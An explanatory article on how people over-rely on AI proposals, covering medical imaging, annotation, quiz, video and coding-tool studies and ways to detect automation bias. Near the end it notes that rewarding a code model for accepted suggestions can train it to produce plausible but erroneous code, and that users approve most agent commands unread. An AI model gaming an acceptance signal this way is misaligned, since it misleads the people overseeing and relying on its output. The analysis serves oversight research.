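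Participants' first judgements were 13.1 points less accurate on the examinations the AI got right than on those it got wrong. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they were 5.1 points more accurate on the examinations it got right. The two changes in accuracy therefore differ by 18.2 points, which suggests much more influence than the final 5.1-point gap does alone. In the mammography experiment, a difference in difficulty could have distorted the gap in either direction.

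The before-and-after comparison is also flawed, because Rainey and colleagues calculated the initial accuracy from single images and the final accuracy from whole examinations. A fracture may be visible from one angle and not another, so seeing all the images could raise accuracy without the AI's help. If it did, the AI's right diagnoses raised accuracy by less than 13.4 points, and its wrong ones lowered it by more than 4.8.

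The fall after wrong diagnoses was also not statistically significant, and it is based on only 92 final decisions. Participants did not work under clinical conditions. Forty viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone and three on a diagnostic workstation.

### Quiz teams that rarely gave up a right answer

People do not always follow wrong advice so readily. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, who played 24 matches with 16 AI systems. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and chose a final answer. The study covers 1,440 of these decisions.

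The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time and their final answers 81.4%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.2% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 77.5%.

In the version of *AI, Take the Wheel* published in July 2026, over-reliance (giving up a right answer for a wrong one from an AI) was 1.5%, and under-reliance (failing to adopt a right AI answer after a wrong first answer) was 3.7%. The preprint, posted in May, gives 1.7% and 3.9%, which lead to the same conclusion. The published version still has placeholder headings in its appendix and small inconsistencies in its text.

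The rate of over-reliance is low partly because it includes cases in which at least one AI supported the team's right answer, giving the team little reason to switch. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, more than 10% of teams with a right answer abandoned it. Similarly, under-reliance rose to 60.7% in the rare cases where one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other was right.

The definition of over-reliance matters even more. Teams had no answer or were unsure on 50.7% of the questions, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The adopted answer was right 73.4% of the time, so teams adopted a wrong AI answer in roughly 13% of all decisions. Under the traditional view, all of these are over-reliance, but Gor and colleagues count only those in which the team initially had the right answer.

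Their stricter definition suits the game, because a wrong bonus answer carried no penalty and an AI's guess was better than no answer. It would suit a hospital less well, because a doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test. A hospital would want to know how many wrong proposals its doctors accepted, including when the doctor had no right answer to begin with.

The teams did learn to tell some right answers from wrong ones. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 87.5% by the end (75.0% in the preprint). Each round had its own theme, so easier choices in later rounds may explain part of the rise. The players also saw how well each AI performed, which workers who correct drafts often don't.

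Ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the AI was right, but teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. When teams revised an answer based on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they used their own knowledge.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

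A planted error tests only whether people catch errors of that kind. The screening in the EduPanel experiment was fair to the experts, but it removed errors they could catch only with knowledge from outside the video, and experts may miss those most often.

One of the videos contained such a mistake. The narrator said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it before division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI noticed the mistake. If it had made the same mistake, the experts would probably have accepted that too, and the screened test would not have revealed the problem.

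Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones because they don't match the text around them. Dong and colleagues replaced the AI's scores but don't report whether they rewrote its reasons to match. If they didn't, people could easily notice a score of 1 next to a paragraph of praise. Real errors often come with a convincing explanation, so a realistic test would use errors the AI has made before, inserted into similar cases with their original explanations.

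Another difference is how common the errors are. About 8% of the AI's original scores were two or more points away from the reference, but the researchers had altered 28% of the scores the experts saw. People who keep finding errors may become more suspicious, so they accept less readily and catch more errors than they would in ordinary work. The workers in the emissions experiment who began with three wrong suggestions did not react this way.

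If the experts keep rejecting 44% of wrong scores and 10% of right ones, then as errors become rarer, a smaller share of the rejected scores will be wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 scores.

| Share of scores that are wrong | Wrong scores rejected | Right scores rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0 | 7.5 | 59% |
| 8% | 3.5 | 9.2 | 28% |

At the lower error rate, most rejections would be mistaken, even though the experts tell right proposals from wrong ones equally well. A team should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals separately and calculate the expected accuracy from the AI's real error rate. People's accuracy in a session full of planted errors is a poor predictor of their accuracy in normal work.

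Small samples are the other main limit. Suppose a reviewer sees 30 planted errors and accepts none. If the true acceptance rate for wrong proposals were 9.5%, the chance of this result would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could therefore be almost 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 errors with none accepted.

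The uncertainty is larger for reviewers who make some mistakes. P accepted 8 of 20 wrong proposals, which is consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 61%. Even if P's acceptance rate for right proposals were known exactly, d′ could be between 1.0 and 2.1.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Thirty copies of the same spelling mistake mostly test whether a person notices that mistake. The 312 ratings of planted errors in the EduPanel experiment likewise come from only 12 people and 26 errors, so they provide less information than 312 independent tests would.

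In everyday work, planting enough errors takes a long time. If a team plants an error in one of every 50 proposals, a reviewer has to handle 15,000 proposals to see 300 planted errors. The team also has to keep a list of these errors and remove any that the reviewer misses before anyone uses the results. The team can reach 300 sooner by combining data from several reviewers, but a good group average could still hide one person who accepts almost everything.

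## When several people correct the same proposal

Having several people correct the same proposals and checking whether their answers agree is easier and more common than planting errors. When people work independently, agreement is some evidence that they are right, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. People who correct the same draft are not independent, so their answers can move closer together even if the draft is poor.

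### How a shared draft raises agreement

Suppose each person has their own estimate, x, and all of them give the proposal, p, the same weight of advice, w:

final answer = (1 − w)x + wp

Everyone sees the same proposal, so the term wp is the same in every answer, and the answers differ only in (1 − w)x. If people's own estimates have variance σ², their final answers have variance (1 − w)²σ². This variance doesn't depend on the proposal or the truth, so the spread shrinks by the same amount however good the proposal is.

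The error does depend on the proposal. If people's own estimates centre on the truth and the proposal is off by b, the expected squared error of one final answer is:

(1 − w)²σ² + w²b²

For example, let the truth be 50, the spread (standard deviation) of people's own estimates 10, and w 0.5.

| Proposal | Spread between people | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average of five people |
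|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 54 | 5 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 70 | 5 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

A team that sees only the spread can't tell the proposal of 54 from the proposal of 70. Collecting more answers doesn't help much either, because averaging cancels individual errors but not a shared one. The proposal of 60 makes each person more accurate but the average of five people less accurate. A shared draft is therefore riskier for a project that collects five answers per item than for one that collects a single answer.

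The result depends on everyone giving the proposal the same weight. If half the people adopt the proposal of 70 and the others ignore it, the spread rises from 10 to 12.2. Labels behave similarly, because nobody can move halfway to a label. Suppose people who work alone are right on 80% of yes/no questions, so two of them agree 68% of the time. If each person accepts a wrong proposal half the time, regardless of their own view, agreement on those questions falls to 52%. If each accepts it 90% of the time, agreement rises to 85%, although only 8% of their answers are right.

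In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues warn of "spurious agreement" and "spurious disagreement" when annotators edit the same machine output. They cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of grammatical tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. The increase can be much larger on subjective tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, all five annotators agreed 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted a model's labels.

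### Prostate outlines that moved away from the reference

*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) measured both agreement and accuracy. Two oncologists with over ten years of experience each outlined the prostate and nearby organs from scratch on scans of 15 patients, twice, at least two weeks apart. Two months later, they corrected an AI's outlines of the same scans, again twice. The researchers told the oncologists there were 30 patients so that they would not expect repeats. A panel of three specialists then drew a reference outline for each structure.

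The table gives average Dice scores, first for outlines drawn from scratch and then for corrected AI outlines. The comparisons with the reference include ten extra patients.

| Structure | AI alone and reference | The two doctors | First doctor and reference | Second doctor and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
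| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.93 |

The doctors agreed more on every structure, but whether they became more accurate depended on how good the AI's draft was. The AI outlined the bladder well, and the corrected outlines were slightly better than those drawn from scratch. It outlined the prostate poorly, and although both doctors improved its outlines, their corrected versions were less accurate than the ones they drew from scratch (p = 0.030 and 0.045).

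Before they saw the AI's outlines, each doctor's prostate outlines overlapped more with the reference than with the other doctor's, as we would expect if their errors were independent. Afterwards, the two doctors' outlines overlapped more with each other than with the reference, which suggests a shared error. The numerical example shows the same reversal. People working alone typically differ by 14 from each other and by 10 from the truth, but when given the proposal of 70, they differ by 7 from each other and by 11 from the truth.

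The overlap between each doctor's own two attempts at outlining the prostate also rose, from 0.86 to 0.90 for the first doctor and from 0.83 to 0.92 for the second. The derivation applies here too, since both attempts started from the same AI outline.

The corrected outlines shared the error of making the middle of the prostate too small. This could make the treatment look better than it was, because a target drawn too small is easier to cover. In one example, the researchers took a radiation plan made for the reference outline and calculated the dose it would deliver to the other outlines. At least 95% of the target area received 65 grays according to the corrected outline and 62 according to the one drawn from scratch, although the corrected outline matched the reference less well. When the researchers made a new plan for each outline, all the plans met the hospital's criteria. But they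 apparently judged each plan by its own outline, so this doesn't show that the plans would have covered the whole prostate.

Arjmandi and colleagues warn that the doctors may have shown automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. They also suggest the doctors may have saved time by knowingly accepting outlines that were good enough. The study didn't record how long the doctors took or why they left parts unchanged, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either one would increase agreement without making the outlines more accurate.

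The study covers only two doctors and one AI product. The panel that drew the reference included two prostate oncologists, and the paper doesn't say whether they were the two doctors in the study. If they were, the reference may favour the way they draw from scratch.

### Retinal lesions that nobody redrew

In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* by Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), three senior specialists marked signs of diabetic eye disease on 51 photographs of the retina. When they worked from scratch, they hardly agreed. The average overlap (IoU) between two specialists was 0.16, and only 0.47 for lesions that both had found.

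One of these specialists and two junior colleagues then corrected an AI's markings on 16 of the photographs. The overlap between annotators was now 0.71. In the final versions, 90% of the lesions came from the AI's draft. Annotators redrew the boundaries of only four of the lesions they kept and left the other 444 unchanged. Unchanged copies of the same shape overlap perfectly, so most of the agreement came from annotators keeping the same AI markings.

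When the annotators changed the AI's proposal, they still disagreed with each other. They deleted 37 of the lesions the AI had marked, but only nine of these were deleted by more than one person. No two annotators added the same lesion.

Agreement rose most for microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. When the specialists worked alone, only 10% of these lesions were marked by all three, and some of the marks were actually dust on the camera lens. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement on the location of microaneurysms was 0.37 without the draft, compared with 0.99 among the annotators who had it. If the AI had marked the dust as a lesion and no annotator had removed the mark, the annotators would have agreed on that error too.

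The annotators removed 13 of the AI's 14 cotton-wool spots, which are pale patches on the retina. The senior specialist also added 20 haemorrhages, while the two junior annotators added one between them. The same specialist had marked about four times as many haemorrhages as either senior colleague in the first phase, so the AI's draft did not remove this habit. The additions lowered agreement on haemorrhages to 0.68. The study has no reference answers, so we can't tell whether the specialist found real haemorrhages that the others missed or marked too many. If they were real, the specialist was the most accurate annotator despite lowering agreement the most.

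Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the quality of the AI's markings, which needed few corrections. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the annotators trusted the AI too much, and that the change of annotators may explain part of the rise.

### A consensus that includes the assisted answers

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues asked 18 volunteers to divide surveillance-style videos into events and label each event as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with an AI's suggested events and labels. For each of the 30 videos, three people worked with suggestions and three without.

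People took an average of 146 seconds per video with suggestions, 23% less than the 190 seconds they took without them. The 2025 version emphasises the median reduction per person, which is larger, at 35%.

The researchers measured agreement with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 when two people divide a video identically and about 0 when they match only by chance. Pairs who saw suggestions scored 0.67, and pairs who didn't scored 0.62. To check whether the suggestions had distorted people's judgement, the researchers combined all six annotations of each video into a consensus. People with suggestions scored 0.64 against this consensus and people without scored 0.63, and the researchers concluded in the 2025 version that the suggestions did no harm.

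That conclusion doesn't follow, because half of each consensus came from people who had seen the suggestions. Suppose people without suggestions think an event starts at 50 seconds on average, and a suggestion of 70 moves the others' average to 60. The average of all six people is 55, which is five seconds from each group's average. Two groups of equal size are always equally far from their combined average, however much the suggestions moved one of them. The actual consensus used a majority rule instead of an average, but that may favour the assisted group, since its members agree more with each other.

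AMI also does not depend on label names. If suggestions led people to swap "normal" and "abnormal" throughout a video, the score would stay the same.

A better test would compare answers within mixed pairs, in which one person saw the suggestions and the other didn't. If suggestions only make answers vary less, the average squared difference in mixed pairs should be halfway between the averages for the two kinds of unmixed pair. If suggestions also shift the average answer, mixed pairs will differ by more, and the excess equals the square of the shift. In the example with the proposal of 70, the averages are 200 for two people who work alone, 50 for two who see the proposal and 225 for mixed pairs. The halfway point is 125, so the excess is 100 and the shift is 10. This test needs no reference answer, but it can't show whether the shift was an improvement.

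The 2026 version, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, no longer treats the consensus as a ground truth and says that a similar match with it does not rule out anchoring, although the consensus still includes all six annotations. Visual similarity among the moments within each event scored 0.28 without suggestions and 0.41 with them, which the 2025 version took as a sign of higher quality. The 2026 version points out that the score uses the same kind of image model that produced the suggestions, so a higher score may only mean that people's answers moved closer to the model's.

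It also reports that people left 24% of the suggestions unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65% and gave 50% a different label. These figures are much better evidence that people checked the suggestions than a match with the consensus would be. People deleted none, perhaps because they had to copy suggestions into their own workspace and could leave out the ones they didn't want.

### When a draft removes only noise

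Shared drafts can make data more consistent without changing what anyone thinks. Two people can recognise the same event and still mark its start half a second apart, or trace the same organ with slightly different strokes. These differences carry no information, so there is good reason to remove them.

The 2026 version of the video study argues that this is mostly what happened. With suggestions, the spread of people's end times for the same event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, while the variety of event labels hardly changed (1.18 to 1.17). People with suggestions also differed more in how many events they marked, so they didn't all copy the AI's structure.

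The figures for labels are weak support, though. They measure how varied a video's labels are, and labels can vary because people disagree or because the video contains several events. If everyone agrees that the first half of a video shows a fight and the second half an empty street, each label covers half of the total. The result is the same if half of the people label the whole video "fight" and the other half label it "empty street".

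*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger support. Four annotators marked the grammar of Czech sentences, linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. For each text, two of them worked from scratch and the other two corrected a program's draft. Measured against a gold standard, annotators linked 96.5% of words correctly with either method. When the relation also had to be correct, accuracy was 95.0% with drafts and 94.5% without. Drafts also made the annotations more consistent. The program linked about 93% of words correctly in similar texts, so its drafts probably contained few errors that both correctors could miss. The experiment is too small to rule out a difference in accuracy of about one percentage point in either direction.

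Outlines can show the same benefit. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, outlines of organs in the head and neck varied less when doctors started from an AI's draft, and most of the outlines matched the reference well. The bladder results in the prostate study also fit this pattern.

### Showing people different drafts

Researchers can test whether proposals remove noise or change people's answers by randomly giving people different proposals for the same item. The final answers should have the same average whichever proposal people saw if proposals only remove noise, but the averages will differ if people lean towards the proposal they saw. With the weight of 0.5 used above, people who see a proposal of 54 average 52, and people who see 70 average 60. Dividing the 8-point difference between these averages by the 16 points between the proposals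 gives the weight, without asking anyone for a first answer.

Berzak and colleagues used this design on 360 English sentences written by language learners. For each sentence, five trained students took randomly assigned roles. One analysed the sentence's grammar from scratch, and a second reviewed that analysis. A third corrected a draft analysis by a program called Turbo, and a fourth corrected a draft by another program, RBG. The researchers then scored both programs against each of the three resulting answer keys.

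| Answer key | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's drafts | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's drafts | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The programs scored equally well against the key made from scratch, but each outscored the other against the key that began as its own draft. Less random noise can't explain this, because it would not favour a different program in each key. The students leaned towards the draft they saw, even though they had months of experience and had to mark each word as approved or corrected.

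The fifth student judged the places where the keys differed, without knowing where each answer came from. When the keys linked a word differently, the judges preferred the key made from scratch to the Turbo key 64% of the time and to the RBG key 61% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the harm from drafts, because two people worked on the key made from scratch and only one on each of the others. The comparison between the Turbo and RBG keys doesn't have this problem.

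Most of the damage came from answers that only one program had given. When a student approved such a link and the key made from scratch differed, the judges preferred the key's answer about 78% of the time. When both programs had given the approved link, the judges preferred the key's answer 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the parts on which several programs agree and do the rest from scratch. This would save time, but it wouldn't protect against mistakes that the programs share.

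The same design could test whether the video suggestions changed how people judged events. One group would see suggestions that start each event two seconds too early, and another would see suggestions that start it two seconds too late. Separately, the researchers would swap "normal" and "abnormal" on some suggestions for one group only. If people's boundaries followed the suggestions but their labels did not, the suggestions would have affected only the timing. A third group without suggestions and a judge who doesn't know which group gave each answer could then show which answers were more accurate. This takes several people per item, but a team could do it on a small random sample.

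## Using agreement where the correct answer is unknown

Most teams that correct an AI's drafts assign one person to each item and have no reference answers. They do have a log of the AI's proposals and the final answers, often with the time spent, the reviewer's name and the AI's confidence. The log can show that the work has changed or that reviewers differ, but either pattern could have an innocent or a worrying explanation.

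### Four signals in a correction log

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises over time | The AI has improved, or the cases are easier | Reviewers check less |
| Reviewers spend less time per item | They have had practice | They skim |
| Corrections cluster where the AI is unsure | Most of the errors are there | Reviewers ignore items on which the AI is confident but wrong |
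| One reviewer agrees more than the others | They get easier items or make fewer needless edits | They accept drafts unread |

Agreement that stays the same can also be a bad sign. Suppose a hospital's new scanner raises the share of AI drafts that are wrong from 5% to 15%. If reviewers fix 80% of the wrong drafts and change nothing else, their agreement would fall from 96% to 88%, while reviewers who accept everything would stay at 100%.

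The time people spend depends on the cases. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two ophthalmologists in Seoul mark signs of diabetic eye disease on 36 images. For each image, one doctor corrected an AI's draft and the other worked from scratch, and they swapped roles between two groups of images. Overall, drafts made no significant difference to the time. Doctors with drafts were 7 seconds faster on images with few lesions and 18 seconds slower on images with many, but both differences could be due to chance. A run of healthier patients could therefore make drafts look more efficient even if nobody worked differently.

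Very short times are more informative than averages. A physician who approves a 300-word note after four seconds can't have read it.

Reviewers' corrections can cluster where the AI is unsure while many errors remain elsewhere. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 items and gets 20 wrong, and is unsure about 200 and gets 40 wrong. Reviewers who check only the unsure items may fix all 40 errors there, but the other 20, a third of the total, remain. The clustering is more reassuring if reviewers can't see the AI's confidence, because they must then have noticed the problems themselves.

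Differences between reviewers can be large and stable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions an AI had shown programmers at a large technology company. A programmer's acceptance rate over the previous week was among the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion. This could reflect habit, but some programmers may also work on code that suits the AI, and acceptance was also related to the project's history.

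Acceptance didn't clearly rise with the quality of the AI either. Newer versions of the company's code editor tended to come with newer AI models, yet accepted suggestions came from older versions on average. People may have liked the newer models less, or those who rarely update their software may accept more suggestions.

Assigning items to reviewers at random removes differences in difficulty. If two reviewers each handle 500 random items and agree with the AI on 90% and 97%, the gap is 7 percentage points, give or take 3. The team then knows that the reviewers work differently, but not which of them is more accurate.

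### When overlap rises and editing time falls

In *ESR Essentials* practice recommendations for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) advise hospitals to track two of these signals together: the Dice score of an AI's outlines and the time radiologists spend adjusting them. They warn that if the same model's Dice score rises while adjustment time falls, "automation bias could be at play".

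The warning makes most sense if the Dice score compares the AI's draft with the corrected outline. An unchanged model should draw the same outline for the same scan, so if its drafts get closer to the corrected outlines, either the scans or the corrections have changed. The drop in time adds only limited evidence, since people who make fewer changes often finish sooner.

The average Dice score can rise and the average time can fall just because the cases get easier. Suppose easy scans have an average Dice score of 0.96 and take 2 minutes, while hard ones score 0.84 and take 8 minutes. If the share of easy scans rises from 50% to 75%, the average Dice score rises from 0.90 to 0.93 and the average time falls from 5 minutes to 3.5, even though radiologists treat every scan as before.

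The table lists other possible causes.

| Cause | Overlap | Time | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists check less | rises | falls | Compare with outlines drawn without the draft |
| Cases are easier | rises | falls | Compare scans of the same kind and difficulty |
| Practice with the editing tools | about the same | falls | Look at new and experienced staff separately |
| Radiologists stop making trivial edits | rises | falls | Ask experts whether the missing edits mattered |
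| Staff redraw the worst drafts outside the system | rises | falls | Count the scans missing from the log |
| The supplier quietly updates the software | rises | falls | Run the current version on old scans |

Practice alone explains the falling time better than it explains the rising overlap between drafts and final reports. A hospital can rule out easier cases and software updates as causes by putting some scans from the first month back in the queue, unannounced, with their original drafts. If radiologists now edit those drafts less than they did the first time, the radiologists have changed, though they may have done so for a good reason, such as learning which edits don't affect treatment.

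The words "same AI model" matter because Chupetlovska and colleagues also recommend retraining models on corrected outlines. Retraining is meant to increase overlap and reduce editing. But if radiologists leave errors in the outlines, the model can learn those errors and match the final versions even more closely.

The recommendations don't say how large a change should cause concern. A rise in overlap is a reason to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't show that radiologists are checking the drafts, because overlap can't rise for those who accepted everything from the start.

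### A blind sample and an expert sample

To investigate, a team needs some answers from people who haven't seen the proposals and some judgements from independent experts. For example, suppose a factory's AI marks 10,000 photographs of machine parts a month as damaged or sound. Reviewers correct the labels, and 94% of their final answers match the AI's. The team could do the following:

1. A program picks 400 photographs at random. They go through normal correction, and the reviewers don't know which ones they are.
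2. A different reviewer labels each of the 400 without seeing the AI's label or the corrected one.
3. Experts label every photograph on which the two reviewers differ, plus 100 random ones from the rest. They see none of the earlier answers.
4. The team compares the blind answers, the corrected answers and the experts' answers.

The sample size depends on how precise the result has to be. If the team expects people to agree with the AI a share p of the time without seeing its labels, and wants a margin of error of m, it needs about:

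n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ m)²

With 80% agreement, a margin of 4 percentage points requires 384 photographs, which the team rounds up to 400. A margin of 2 points would require 1,537. The margins are wider if only two or three reviewers give all the answers.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Blind answer | Corrected answer | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the AI | Matches the AI | 312 |
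| Differs | Matches the AI | 64 |
| Matches the AI | Differs | 8 |
| Differs | Differs | 16 |

Blind agreement was 80% (320/400), and agreement after correction was 94% (376/400). Seeing the AI's labels therefore raised agreement by 14 points, give or take 4.

The two reviewers gave different answers on 72 photographs. Suppose the experts side with the corrected answer on 40 of them and the blind answer on 32. The AI's labels would then have produced a net gain of 8 correct answers in 400 photographs, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The team would know that the labels influence people but not whether they help. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 photographs, which the team could collect in a little over four months. If the experts had sided with the corrected answer on 56 of the 72, the gain would have been 10 points, and 400 photographs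 would have been enough to show that the labels help.

The two reviewers agreed with each other on the other 328 photographs. If the experts find 5 errors among the 100 they check, about 16 of the 328 labels are probably wrong, and the corrected labels are about 88% accurate overall. These estimates are rough, because 5 errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate between about 2% and 11%.

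| Part of the check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Routine agreement on all 10,000 photographs | Has the amount of correction changed, and for whom? |
| 400 blind answers | How often would people have agreed with the AI anyway? |
| Experts on the 72 differences | Do the AI's labels make people more or less accurate? |
| Experts on 100 of the rest | How many errors do both reviewers miss? |

If correcting a label takes one minute and labelling from scratch takes a minute and a half, the blind answers take 10 hours and the experts' work just over 4. Together, they take about 9% of the time reviewers spend on corrections in a month, or 3% of a quarter's correction time if the team repeats the check every quarter. The team can use planted errors to measure how often people accept wrong labels, but not how many real errors get through.

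Repeating the check also helps explain a rise in routine agreement. If blind agreement rises by the same amount, the cases have probably become easier, the AI has improved, or people have learned to judge cases the way it does. If blind agreement stays the same, people now follow the AI's labels more often, and the experts can say whether that is an improvement.

The study by Kim and colleagues shows why blind answers aren't enough by themselves. Doctors confirmed significantly more lesions with the AI's drafts, mostly microaneurysms, which are easy to miss. Kim and colleagues describe this as a gain in sensitivity, but nobody checked whether the extra lesions were real. The AI's average precision on test images never rose above 0.55, so many of its markings were false alarms by the hospital's labels. Kim and colleagues call for a study of how often doctors confirm such false alarms.

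A team can also use early results to plan a larger study. With 36 pairs of images, the margin of error for the difference in time was about 11 seconds either way. Reducing it to 5 seconds would take about 170 pairs.

### Combining answers without showing the AI's

An organisation can also always keep people's answers independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

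The researchers tested the method on ten existing datasets with 41,809 yes/no choices by 1,229 people. For each case, they paired answers that people had given without AI, worked out what the method would have decided, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

| Task | AI accuracy | Gain over AI advice (points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
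| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Re-arrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 83% | 4.7* | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0* | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1* | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 0.3* | 30% |

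\* The 95% interval includes zero.

The method did better in all ten datasets, though four of the gains are uncertain. Berger and colleagues report an overall gain of 4.45 points. This is higher than the simple average of the ten gains, 3.4 points, probably because 62% of the cases came from the re-arrest data.

The method works because people who have already formed an opinion tend to keep it. When the AI was right and the first person initially disagreed, that person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, while an independent second person gave the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was initially right, that person kept their answer 80% of the time after seeing the advice, but the second person was right only 47% of the time, since cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

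The method gains about 10 points when the AI is right and loses about 12 when the AI is wrong. If those figures stayed the same, the method would stop helping if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

The people also have to be reasonably good at the task. If people are right a share h of the time, the AI is right a share m of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then:

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

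The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If h is 0.8 and m is 0.85, accuracy is 91%. For the hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the formula gives about 70%, far below the AI's accuracy alone.

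Berger and colleagues compared the method with 16 ways of explaining the AI's judgement. It was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three losses all involved hotel reviews, where people who saw the AI's label and its accuracy beat the method by 6 points. Three of the 11 wins are less impressive because people in those comparisons saw explanations without the AI's answer.

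The method uses more labour than ordinary advice, since 20% to 49% of cases need a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for those cases, and pairing someone with a strong second person produced larger gains. But the comparison doesn't show how well people with AI advice would have done with the same extra help. A live trial could also turn out differently, because a second person who knows they are settling a disagreement may judge more carefully.

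Much correction work doesn't suit the method, because two people never draw exactly the same outline or write the same paragraph, and a third version wouldn't resolve the difference. The method also loses the time saved by starting from a draft. In the Polish emotion project, labelling from scratch took 50% longer than correction. At that pace, the method would take about twice as long as correction if a third of the items needed a second person.

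A team could still use agreement for the yes/no parts of a larger task. For example, doctors and an AI could decide separately whether a retinal image contains a lesion, and a doctor could then correct the AI's outline of each confirmed lesion.

### Acceptance rates in coding tools

Companies that sell AI coding tools collect acceptance data on a much larger scale. According to GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026), organisations can track how their programmers use its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's guide to these figures says that a rising acceptance rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness". The rate can also rise because the tool shows fewer suggestions.

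In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe such a case at Cursor, which makes a code editor. They trained their model with rewards for suggestions that users accepted and penalties for those that users rejected, so it learned to make no suggestion when acceptance was unlikely. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, assuming the figures cover equal amounts of use. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but these figures don't show that the accepted code was better. If users accept plausible code that contains errors, this training rewards the model for producing such code.

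A heavy focus on acceptance could also favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. GitHub therefore began to count how many accepted characters remain in the code, too. It reports that its new model has a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more of these retained characters. Counting retained characters excludes code that programmers accept and soon delete, but it still includes errors that nobody notices.

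AI agents ask people to approve actions as well as text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. The company suggests that many users approve requests without reading them, although it accepts that most requests are probably safe. The approval rate can't show whether users read the requests, because dangerous commands are probably so rare that rejecting them would barely lower it.

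Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which may mean they read plans more carefully. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

Anthropic has better evidence from a test in which 1,053 paid professionals each received one planted request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop suggests growing inattention but doesn't establish it, because each person saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

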